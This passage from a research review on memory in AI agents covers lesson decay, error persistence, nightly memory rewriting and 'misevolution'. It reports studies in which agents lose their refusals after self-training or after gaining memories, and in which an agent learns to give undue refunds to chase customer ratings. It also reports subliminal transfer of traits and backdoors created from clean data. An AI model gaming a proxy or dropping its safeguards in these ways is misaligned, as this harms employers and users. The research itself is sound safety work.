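| Model | Without memory | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
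| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four declined from their best scores, but the best of several scores will be partly luck, which exaggerates the decline. It is fairer to compare the last column with the first, which shows the scores without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points higher, GLM 5.2 ended with the same score, and the other two ended 10 points lower. With only 50 test puzzles, a 10-point difference could easily be chance. The table is better evidence that the early benefits of memory often don't last than that memory leaves capable agents worse off.

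The same caution applies to a test of seven published memory systems, each of which declined from its best score in at least one setting. Longer prompts don't seem to explain the losses. When Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles, accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

Memory also caused failures in ordinary programming work. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined failed attempts by agents using five memory systems at 76 coding tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. After manual inspection, the paper attributed 115 failures to memory. The agents tended to treat an old solution as the answer without checking whether it suited the new task. Sticking to a remembered solution despite conflicting evidence was the least common of the paper's four kinds of failure.

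### How an error can outlive its lesson

An error in a text memory can survive because each new version copies it from the last. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in an agent's memory. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted records remained, and 97% of the agent's wrong answers cited one of them. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, call this persistence "self-consistency bias". In the one run they examined claim by claim, some false claims survived even after the agent had observed evidence against them. They point out that a memory can reduce this bias by forgetting everything, so a test should also measure how many true claims survive.

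Deleting the false claim may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a less direct route, which they call error reproduction:

1. The agent reads a faulty lesson, such as a rule to put food on the table before heating it.
2. It acts on the lesson, and the log of its actions goes into memory.
3. Someone deletes the lesson, but the log stays.
4. The agent later writes a new lesson from several logs, including that one. It may treat the repeated actions as a sensible procedure and write the same faulty rule again.

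Wang and colleagues break the risk into three parts. Let q be the chance that the logs behind a new lesson include one made under a faulty lesson, α the chance that the new lesson is then faulty too, and η the chance that the agent stores it. The chance that a faulty lesson leads to another stored faulty lesson in this way is

q·α·η

If the three values were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, this would happen for 16% of new lessons. Deleting the original lesson doesn't change the logs, so q stays the same until the agent stops retrieving them. Better checks before storage would reduce η. The formula doesn't show that errors multiply, because a lesson written from clean logs might be faulty just as often.

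The researchers looked for this pattern in six combinations of model and task. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate on held-out tasks was at least 5 percentage points lower when it retrieved the lesson than when it did not. In most of the six, lessons descended from a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld.

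This is only an association. A hard type of task would lower the success rate for both an old lesson and its descendants, even if neither contained an error. The flags are also unreliable, since a lesson could be flagged after only three uses. If the agent solves half of its tasks anyway, a harmless lesson with three uses has an even chance of being flagged. The paper doesn't give the number of lessons in each group, so the largest gap may be based on very few lessons.

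A separate test checked whether faulty lessons change an agent's behaviour. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of 30 AppWorld tasks without lessons, 40% with useful ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. With wrong lessons it solved only about one task fewer than with none, which is weak evidence that faulty lessons change behaviour, and the test did not follow the later steps in the chain. Testing the whole chain would require planting a faulty lesson, letting the agent act on it, deleting it, and counting how often it came back compared with an agent that had never seen it.

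### Writing lessons for one task only

Wang and colleagues propose a memory design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps the logs and their outcomes but no lessons. For each task, the agent retrieves logs of similar tasks. It can read them directly, extract useful patterns of action from successful attempts, write a higher-level plan from those attempts, or write warnings based on failed ones. It usually chooses the method that has worked best on similar tasks, but sometimes tries others. Afterwards, it discards the written guidance.

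Across three models and three sets of tasks, Anti-Persistence succeeded on an average of 59.9% of held-out tasks. Keeping only logs gave 53.5%, keeping only lessons gave 49.0%, and keeping both gave 49.3%. The most direct test of discarding lessons compared two versions that wrote guidance when needed, one that threw it away and one that stored it.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
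|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding helped both models, but it helped the weaker one much more. When GPT-5.5 screened Qwen's lessons before storage, an agent that kept only lessons raised its success rate on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding even these screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

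The advantage over simply keeping logs is less secure, because on shopping the reported advantage depends on having picked the right settings. The paper reports Qwen's results for eight other settings of three parameters, such as how many logs to retrieve and how quickly old outcomes lose influence. On household chores, all eight still beat plain logs, which scored 84.4%, but on shopping all eight scored below plain logs, which reached 50.7%.

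Feedback can also still occur, since temporary guidance affects the agent's actions, the logs record those actions, and later guidance draws on the logs. Recording outcomes should help, because the agent can then treat a failed attempt as something to avoid rather than copy. This gives Anti-Persistence some of the protection that Xiong's agents got from known answers.

An outcome can still be right for the wrong reason. *Hippo* (2026) gives an example from GitLab, a site for hosting code. One task was to find which of the user's projects had more than 100 stars, and the correct answer was that none did. The model that wrote the lessons had access to this answer and wrote a lesson to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A" although there were projects to list, and it failed all eight attempts at each. With a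 later lesson that explained how to sort the projects and check their stars, it succeeded every time. By then, the developers had both hidden the answers from the lesson writer and filtered out lucky successes, so the example doesn't show which change mattered.

### Checking each update before it lasts

Another approach keeps the rewriting but tries to make each update more accurate. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, trained a small language model to maintain a memory of facts from documents and conversations. The model reads one chunk of text at a time and can write, revise or delete entries. A second language model then scores the update on three questions:

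- Coverage: did the important information in the new text reach the memory?
- Preservation: did valid older entries survive undamaged?
- Faithfulness: does the new text or the old memory support everything that changed?

During training, the first model produces several possible updates from the same text and memory. The program rewards updates with higher scores and also trains the model to prefer the best-scoring one to the worst. Without the score in the reward, average performance on a set of memory tasks fell from 66.3 to 58.7.

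The method targets errors like those made by two earlier systems. One placed Voltaire among the writers of the 17th century, although the source text put him in the 18th. The other recorded a list of sample commands, such as adding an email address to a contact list, as things the user had done. The trained model left out important information in 8.08% of updates, corrupted a fact in 0.14% and invented one in 0.01%. Yang and colleagues report that these rates are 40%, 79% and 50% lower than those of the best earlier system for each type of error.

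Small corruption rates still add up over many updates. If corruptions occur independently at 0.14% per update, the chance of at least one in 400 updates is about 43%. At the best earlier system's rate, which works out at about 0.67%, the chance would be about 93%. Omissions are much more common, and they matter for lessons because a missing condition can make a correct rule misleading.

The scoring model compares each update with the new text and the existing memory but not with the original records, so it could miss a slow drift in which every step looks reasonable. It also has no independent way to recognize a false statement in the text it receives. Yang and colleagues tested the method on stored facts rather than on lessons from an agent's own actions, so it might not prevent the decline that Zhang and colleagues found.

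An agent can also test its lessons against results. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many new lessons helped on tasks like the one they came from but hurt on tasks just outside their proper range, and that broad lessons did the most harm. In its method, the agent tries each lesson on similar tasks, borderline tasks and old tasks from its archive before storing it, and narrows or rejects the lesson if the results are poor. This could catch a lesson that has lost its preconditions, if the agent has kept suitable old tasks and can tell whether it solved them.

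## Nightly memory rewriting: errors stored and errors corrected

In the puzzle experiments, an agent's lessons got worse even though every solution behind them was correct. But records of real work contain mistakes, as do the notes an agent has already written. An agent that rewrites its memory between sessions may notice that something doesn't fit and leave it out, or copy the mistake into notes it will trust the next morning. In one piece of work from November 2026, Claude models stored false details as fact, while in another from the same month they found a false note and fixed it.

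### Preparing answers between questions

Both follow an idea that Lin, Snell and colleagues introduced in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025). Normally a language model receives some background material c, such as a code repository, at the same moment as a question q, and does all its reasoning then. Lin and colleagues had the model read the material earlier, while it would otherwise be idle, and rewrite it with inferences that might be useful later:

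S(c) → c′, and then T(q, c′) → a

Here S is the offline rewrite, c′ the rewritten material, T the step that answers the question and a the answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, models using the rewritten material needed about a fifth as much computation at question time to reach the same accuracy. More offline work raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set and 18% on the other. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. The method helped most when the question was easy to predict from the material. On the easier set, a model with plenty of time to answer did slightly better with the original text than with the rewrite.

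These experiments measured cost and accuracy, and the background material was sound. But c′ replaces c, so a wrong inference in c′ could affect the answers to all ten questions, and the model could not check it against the original.

### Distorted dreams as protection against overfitting

In 2021, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that a learner can benefit from consolidating a distorted record of its experience rather than the most accurate one it has. According to his overfitted brain hypothesis, one day is a small and repetitive sample of life, and a brain that learned it too exactly would mistake that day's accidents for general rules. Dreams, he proposed, replay the day in distorted form, which makes the accidents harder to learn. Engineers do something similar when they add random noise to a network's training examples.

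A little algebra shows why noise can help. Suppose a learner predicts y by multiplying an input x by a weight w, and we add noise δ to the input, with an average of zero and a variance of v. The average squared error becomes

(y − wx)² + v·w²

The second term penalizes large weights, so the learner settles on a smaller one. In the simulation by Sun and colleagues, this is the correction the neocortical student needed. If we measure v on the same scale as coverage c, noise makes the student learn a fraction c/(c + v) of the value that best fits its stored examples. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, setting v to 0.25 gives 80% for an input with ordinary coverage and 17% for one that the examples barely cover. Those are the best fractions in the earlier table, and the student reaches both without having to know when to stop. (The calculation is an illustration and comes from neither Hoel nor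 Sun.)

The benefit depends on the noise averaging out over many differently distorted copies, so a learner that sees and keeps only one distorted copy stores a wrong record.

Hoel's hypothesis predicts that distorted replay should cost little on material the learner has memorized and should improve its performance in new situations.

### Ten simulated days

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tested that prediction on Claude Opus 5.5, with fixed weights and a text memory. The model had ten days of simulated conversation, at about 130,000 tokens a day, roughly as much as an American reads and hears daily. Every night it read the day's transcript alongside its current memory, then added, updated or merged entries. Zou told it in the prompt that the transcript would be gone by morning. The memory's size limit rose from 19,500 tokens after the first night to 117,000 after the tenth, or about 9%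 of the ten days' text.

Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted 5, 10, 20 or 40% of the messages in one of two ways. Detail corruption made a message wrong but plausible by swapping in a detail from elsewhere, inventing one, or substituting a message from an earlier day. For instance, a question about which state produces the most peaches became one about cherries. Random-text corruption replaced half of the chosen messages with passages from *Moby-Dick* and scattered words from the novel through the other half.

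Zou ran each condition on the same three conversation histories. After the tenth night, the agent answered 84 questions per history about what the user had said. For 22 of them it had to combine facts from more than one conversation.

| What the model rewrote each night | All questions | Questions spanning several conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (memory held only recent messages) | 14% | 0% |
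| Clean transcript | 76% | 71% |
| False details in 5% of messages | 76% | 67% |
| False details in 10% | 71% | 61% |
| False details in 20% | 69% | 59% |
| False details in 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Random text in 5% of messages | 78% | 76% |
| Random text in 10% | 77% | 74% |
| Random text in 20% | 70% | 61% |
| Random text in 40% | 76% | 73% |

The gap between 14% and 76% overstates the case for rewriting. Without a rewrite, the agent kept only the latest messages that fit, which by the end covered most of the last day and nothing earlier. Zou did not test an agent that could search its old transcripts, although agents with access to raw records did best in several of Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

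False details in 40% of messages lowered recall by 17 points (standard deviation 5 across the three histories). At 20%, recall fell by 7 points (standard deviation 7), which could be chance. Random text in 40% of messages made no difference on average (0 ± 2 points), and the dip with random text at 20% is within the normal variation between runs.

So random text reduced recall only slightly, as Hoel's hypothesis predicts, but the predicted benefit in new tasks did not appear. Zou tested for it by hiding 12 facts about the user in each history and checking whether the agent acted on them in new tasks. For example, one user never had more than 15 minutes at a time, but revealed this only by mentioning a plant they had left half repotted. An agent that had learned this should split later jobs into short stages. After clean rewrites, the agent acted on 64% of such facts in tasks like the original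 conversation and 53% in tasks of a different kind. After corrupted rewrites, it acted on 53 to 64% and 36 to 44%, respectively. Results varied so much between histories that the test could have missed a modest benefit, but there is no sign of one.

This is weak evidence against Hoel's idea about brains. The agent saw one corrupted copy of each day, so the distortions could not average out. Its skill at using a fact probably came from its original training rather than from the ten days, as Zou suggests. Zou proposes fairer tests, such as a small model whose weights change every night, or days set in an invented world. The experiment is better evidence about which errors a capable model will store in its notes.

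### Why nonsense was easier to reject than a wrong name

The model detected the random text, although the prompt had not mentioned that any might appear. In one history with 40% random text, its memory after nine nights contained 112 notes marking material as corrupted and no text from *Moby-Dick*. In the matching run with false details, the memory contained one such note. Each count comes from a single run, but both are consistent with the recall scores.

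A better test of whether rewriting filters out errors is the set of questions for which the transcript contained both a corrupted and an intact copy of the answer. When the corruption was random text, the agent answered 79% of 57 such questions correctly. When it was false details, the agent answered only 40% of 67 correctly, compared with 75% under the clean rewrite, so the false answer often displaced the correct one.

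Zou compares this to the misinformation effect in people. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the model to keep the newer version when something had changed, and to note the change. If a user mentions a sister in Leeds on Monday and a sister in Bristol on Thursday, the sensible reading is that she moved. A false detail that came later in the transcript would look like the same kind of update. Zou did not report whether later false details did more damage than earlier ones, which would help to separate this explanation from a general tendency to accept false details.

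The experiment also can't show how much harm the rewriting itself caused. None of the ten conditions paired a corrupted transcript with no rewrite, so there is no comparison learner that saw the same false details and kept them in their original context. By the definition used so far, Zou demonstrated that false details get into memory and stay there for up to ten nights, but did not establish whether the offline pass made them stronger.

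These results all come from one model. A weaker model might fail to recognize *Moby-Dick* as out of place and store it. A stronger one might catch more of the false details, although these were hard to spot because Claude Opus 5.5 itself wrote most of them to be plausible in context.

### No false memory for word lists

On an eleventh day, Zou gave the agent DRM word lists, which lead people to remember a related word, the critical lure, that was not on the list. The model could name the lures for the classic lists, so Zou built new lists from word-association data. The agent never claimed to have seen a lure. In the original experiments, people accepted lures about as often as words they had studied.

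Zou's explanation is that the agent reads its memory as text, so it cannot read back a word that was never written there. The agent can look for the word in the list instead of judging, as people do, whether it feels familiar.

That protection lasts only while the agent keeps the list. The size limit never removed a whole entry in any run, and in a separate test the agent could still recall 93 to 100% of an ordered list. If the agent had compressed its list to "about a dozen words to do with medicine", it would have had only the gist, which *doctor* would fit. Spens and Burgess found that a network that stored lists in compressed form frequently produced lures. The agent therefore probably showed no false memories here because it had to compress the lists so little, and a tighter limit could change the result.

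### A wrong note about Mt. Moon

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a case from the video game *Pokémon Red* in which the notes were wrong but the log was accurate. Anthropic's "dreaming" process lets Claude check its notes against the transcripts of past sessions. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the work, gives the details of the case.

To make progress, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance to the west and its exit to the east. Claude used a Pokémon Center near the entrance as its landmark, but at some point it wrongly noted that the building was on the eastern side. The next time it left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed Mt. Moon and marked it as finished. A few steps later, it fell off a nearby one-way ledge, back onto the road it had taken to the cave.

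The fall should have exposed the mistake, but the navigation tool did not show the drop, and Claude attributed its new position to walking too far west. It fell to the earlier road three times in all. Then it wrote that it should stop going in circles, and when an automatic reply told it to continue, it retreated to the previous town. By the end of the run, it had not reached Cerulean City, the next town.

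Anthropic also ran its dreaming process on the memory folder that contained the wrong location. Claude compared the notes with the transcript, found the error and rewrote the notes. Starting again from the corrected notes, it went straight to Mt. Moon and reached Cerulean City.

This is close to the comparison a test of entrenchment needs, because both runs started from the same experience and only one had the offline pass. The error persisted in the run without it. The agent received new evidence three times, and each time interpreted it to fit the false note. The mice with a false reward memory had an error that was easier to correct, since finding no reward at the remembered spot is hard to explain away.

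The comparison also consists of a single pair of runs, judged by whether the player reached a city, and Anthropic knew beforehand that the folder contained a mistake. To estimate how reliable dreaming is, someone would have to plant many errors and count how many it removes and how many correct notes it spoils.

### What else Anthropic measured

The other results measure how useful an agent's notes are and are only partly about errors. In one test, Claude agents built a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 internal documents of a software company, checking claims against the original files as they worked. On 25 questions, answers based on the wiki alone met 13% of the marking criteria after two dreaming sessions and 48% after 128. Searching the original documents scored 53%, and using both scored 61%. As in the experiments on lessons, the summary did not replace the source, but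 here it helped the agents use the source.

Dreaming also damaged a memory in a simulated company takeover. Several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table at the same time, overwriting each other's entries and leaving terms out. A brief based on the resulting wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then reviewed the failure and revised its own instructions so that one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. This fix again kept more of the original, and coverage improved.

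A third test shows that a note is easier to check later if it includes the evidence for its claim. Claude answered a series of database questions, learned the right answer after each, and could leave notes for the next session. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, left scattered files of untested guesses, while Opus 5 usually wrote down a rule and how it knew the rule was right. Memory helped the newer models considerably. 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, gives Opus 5.5's average score as 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it. However, the right answers gave Claude fresh evidence after each question, and an agent at work seldom gets the right answer after every task.

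The customer version of dreaming has been available since May 2026, when SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’ so they don’t sleep* (2026) reported its announcement. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, dreaming reads an existing memory and, optionally, up to 100 past sessions. It then builds a new memory and keeps the old one, so a customer can go back if the new one is bad. But if a wrong note came from a session outside that set, the process has no record to check it against.

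Some notes load automatically at the start of every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. 机器之心 points out that if one of these notes is wrong, the error loads into every session too.

### Memories that go out of date

Facts that users tell ChatGPT can later stop being true. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how the product's memory has changed. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes during a conversation, usually when the user asked it to, and many of them became outdated. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats. In June 2026, it began to release a more capable version that combines information from many conversations and revises it over time.

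In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went there in July 2026. Without this update, ChatGPT might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user has returned home. ChatGPT can make the correction from the date alone, but only by assuming that the trip took place. If the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the rewrite replaces a true note about a plan with a false note about the past.

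OpenAI tests whether the system carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. It reports that the system got better at recalling facts and substantially better at staying current. The first test should detect a wrong fact, such as one about a user's camera. None of the three tests shows whether a mistake came from the user's words or from the rewriting, or how long the mistake lasted.

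Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and correct it. Their corrections add new evidence from the person who knows best, but only if the user reads the summary and the mistake is prominent enough to appear in it.

### When the log is wrong

Dreaming fixed the note about Mt. Moon because the transcript correctly recorded where the building stood and Claude went back to read it. Zou's agent had neither advantage when the false details were plausible, because its transcript was wrong in places and was no longer available after one reading.

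A simple calculation shows how much depends on the log. Suppose a share e of an agent's notes is wrong. An offline pass checks a share d of the notes and makes them match the log, in which a share r of the relevant entries is wrong. Afterwards the share of wrong notes is

(1 − d)·e + d·r

If 10% of the notes are wrong and the pass checks 80% of all notes, a log with 1% errors reduces the share of wrong notes to 2.8%. A log with 20% errors raises it to 18%, because the pass replaces many true notes with false ones. Repeating the pass moves the share of wrong notes towards the log's error rate, but never past it. This illustrative calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model makes no mistakes of its own while rewriting.

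No experiment has tested the combination that is dangerous according to the formula, in which an agent repeatedly rereads a log containing plausible errors. This combination is realistic because a transcript records what the agent said and did as well as what a game or tool returned. The transcript from Mt. Moon presumably included Claude's statement that it had already passed the mountain. A memory rewrite that gave this statement as much weight as the game's map would have reinforced the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe a similar problem, in which an agent relearns a deleted lesson from logs of the actions it took while following that lesson.

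For 67 questions, the transcript contained both a true version and a false one, and rereading could not have shown for certain which was true. Zou's agent could have stored both, marked the disagreement and asked the user the next day. It mostly missed this opportunity, and once it had written down a single version, it had no reason to ask.

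## Unsafe conduct learned from an agent's own experience

An agent can keep an accurate log, draw a true lesson from it and still learn to behave badly. For example, a customer service agent might notice that customers who get refunds give high ratings. If it then gives refunds at every opportunity, it will lose its employer money. Comparing the agent's notes with the log fixed the false note about Mt. Moon, but it would turn up no mistake here because the observation is correct.

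In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where a self-improving agent changes in unintended ways that cause harm. They looked for it in the agent's model weights, memory, self-written tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it runs for each task), and found unsafe behaviour arising through all four.

### Self-training on harmless problems

To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues mainly used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a language model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and earns a reward when a computer confirms the answer. They followed two models through 200 steps of training and tested them every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful help. The share of safe answers drifted downwards throughout, while the models got better at reasoning. One with 7 billion parameters improved its score on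 a mathematics test from 54.0% to 72.6%.

The training problems contained nothing harmful, and the model received fresh evidence at every step, but only about whether its code worked. Nothing checked that the model still refused to write malware, so refusal was like an old task that is no longer rehearsed. SEAgent, a computer-use agent that trains on increasingly difficult tasks, showed a similar loss. It avoided phishing websites before self-training but not afterwards.

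In a follow-up experiment close to pure replay, Shao and colleagues collected the correct solutions from a whole run of Absolute-Zero and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. The copy gave safe answers 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the model that had learned by reinforcement, and both were less safe than the original. This shows that offline training on harmless, correct records can make a model less safe. Shao and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the decline is pressure to perform well, rather than bad data, but the comparison can't establish that because the two procedures may have changed the weights by different amounts.

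### Memories of finished work

An agent can also become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through 50 real software problems three times and store strategies from its attempts in a memory. They then gave it 160 requests to write malicious code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the memory and 54.4% with it, while the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the memory, the agent neither refused nor produced harmful code.

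The two tests differed in their prompts as well as in the memory. The first prompt described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. The second added several lines encouraging it to use past strategies to complete the current task, which might by itself make a model less likely to refuse. The second prompt was also much longer, and long prompts can change a model's behaviour whatever they contain.

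Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the second possibility by giving seven models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2, memories distilled only from harmless tasks. Every model carried out more harmful tasks with the memory than without it on each of three safety tests. The researchers also tested five of the models with extra system instructions of the same length in place of the memory, and the table averages the results for those five.

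| Share of harmful tasks carried out | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Household tasks in a simulation | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Length alone therefore explains almost none of the change. Retrieving more memories at a time also made GPT-4o less safe, as expected if their content caused the change.

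Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They found that most of the memories described how to get things done, such as opening a container and placing something inside, but not when to stop. However, some of the original responses had been safe because the agent failed to act, rather than because it was cautious. In up to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its commands properly so that it could carry out the task.

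These experiments compare an agent that has experience with one that has none, so they show that experience of harmless work can make an agent less safe. They don't show that consolidation adds to the problem, because they don't compare distilled lessons with the raw records behind them. A memory that stored complete logs might do just as much harm, since those logs would also show the agent carrying out tasks.

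The newest models in both studies date from 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since used the memory test in a wider risk assessment, comparing models with and without a store of interactions that had received good feedback.

### When the rating measures the wrong thing

Refusals may fade because nothing in the agent's experience supports them, whereas the refund habit forms because the agent's experience rewards it. The customer's rating is a proxy for what the employer actually wants, which is to resolve problems fairly and stay in business.

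Some arithmetic shows how consolidation can turn a slightly faulty proxy into a strong habit. Suppose an agent gives an undue refund in 10% of cases and explains the company's policy in the rest. Refunds earn a high rating 90% of the time and explanations 60%. The agent remembers only highly rated cases, and in the next round it acts in the same proportions as its memories. Each round then multiplies the odds of a refund by

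0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

In this hypothetical example, the agent gives undue refunds in 46% of cases after five rounds and in 87% after ten. Every record is accurate, and every rating is new and comes from a real customer. Collecting more ratings would not help, because each new batch also favours refunds.

Checking whether refunds were due would help, even if the check missed most of the undue ones. If an auditor removed a share d of the undue refunds before the agent stored them, the multiplier would be 1.5 × (1 − d). Removing just over a third of them would bring the multiplier below 1, and the habit would shrink.

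Shao and colleagues observed such a habit forming in a simulation. A service agent dealt with 100 customers in turn, each played by a language model, and kept a memory of its actions and the ratings it received. After every ten customers, the researchers tested it on ten questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted one unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. The agent's prompt listed the past success rate of each action, so a single well-rated refund could have put refunds at the top of the list. That may be why the change was sudden, whereas the loss of safety in the weights was gradual. However, the evidence comes from a single simulated run with only ten questions per test.

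In a larger test, seven models used a ready-made memory instead of building one from experience. The test had ten cases each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each memory held three successes and three failures, chosen so that the best-rated action was the wrong one for the new request. For example, a model might issue a refund when asked, "What is your exchange policy?" In one run, the judging model rated an average of 90% of the seven models' responses unsafe in service cases, 80% in sales, 71% in medicine and 31% in finance. No model gave an unsafe response when it had no memory.

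GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. In one case, the user had been shot, and past users had given low ratings to advice to go to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call the emergency services, adding that the low ratings probably came from less serious cases. Shao and colleagues think that obvious danger or illegality triggers a model's safety training, but that a refund the customer isn't owed does not.

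This experiment shows that many models will follow a misleading record of success, but it doesn't show that agents often build such records by themselves. The researchers wrote the memories, and the prompts defined success as a high satisfaction score. Under one published prompt from the interactive version, the simulated customer gives a high score only if a sales agent lies about what a drone can do, and real customers are presumably better judges.

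### Tools and workflows

A tool that an agent writes and keeps is also a kind of consolidated experience. In one example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a program to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can identify patients. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Shao and colleagues didn't compare these agents with ones that wrote new code each time, so it isn't clear how much of this came from reusing old tools.

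An automatic search for the workflow that scored best on programming problems found one that wrote three answers and then chose among them. The agent refused 36.3% of requests for malicious code with the original single-step workflow, but only 5.6% with the new one. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, which is reasonable for ordinary programming but favours the most complete attack when the request is for malware.

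### Attempts to restore safety

The simplest remedy was to tell the coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the agent still solved 60% of a set of software problems. In the cases with misleading ratings, unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Shao and colleagues combined this instruction with task-specific warnings, such as a reminder about safety when writing code, so the warnings may explain some of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they told a puzzle solver to treat its lessons as tentative hints.

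Repairing the weights was harder. Additional training on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. This hints at resistance to correction, but confirming it would require giving the same safety training to a model that had become equally unsafe in some other way.

Zhao and colleagues added harmful tasks to the agent's experience and varied whether its memory stored refusals, completed harmful tasks or both. Storing only completed harmful tasks made GPT-4o steadily less safe. Storing refusals largely prevented this, even when the memory also held completed harmful tasks, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. It seems to have learned a general readiness to refuse, much as the other agents had learned a general readiness to act. In both cases, the lesson no longer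 included the conditions under which it applied.

When agents kept accumulating harmless experience with no stored refusals, their rate of unsafe behaviour rose early and stayed high. This is only weak evidence of entrenchment, because nothing in the harmless tasks would have corrected the agents.

### Traits hidden in self-made data

In each of these cases, a careful reader could find evidence of the problem, such as a memory full of refunds. But training data that a model generates can also carry a trait without any visible sign of it. In experiments published in 2025 and described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained another model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes acquired the first model's preference for cats. This effect is known as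 subliminal learning.

Subliminal learning requires the model that generates the data and the model trained on it to share starting weights. Models from different companies seldom do, but a model that trains on its own output, as in self-distillation, usually meets this condition. Resetting the weights between rounds might not help, since the reset copy has the same starting point as the model that generated the data.

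Researchers disagree about how widely this applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. If that is right, training the whole network might not pass on traits in this way. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether those models were trained with LoRA.

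A related finding bears directly on mixing old and new experience. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. The sequences contained no German, and a student model trained on them alone never answered in German. After the researchers added to the training data 100,000 sequences that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

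Clean data had created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Training for longer on the original 5,000 sequences did not have this effect, and twenty times as many of them produced German at most 4% of the time. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with other kinds of data:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
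|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences from a model told to use German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete names of birds | Answers like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Solutions that cheat a grading test | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits marked with a white patch and labelled 7 | Reads other marked digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The third row matters most for safety. Its trigger was a prompt that told the model its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes use such prompts during training in the hope that a model will link cheating to the instruction and behave well without it. The model behaved as before under an ordinary prompt, but under the trigger it gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to grading. Because the total number of examples was fixed, the mix of clean and poisoned examples contained only about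 190 poisoned ones, yet it did more damage than 970 poisoned examples alone.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a sequence) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the learner can't tell which one goes with German. Suppose it predicts German from

3a + b

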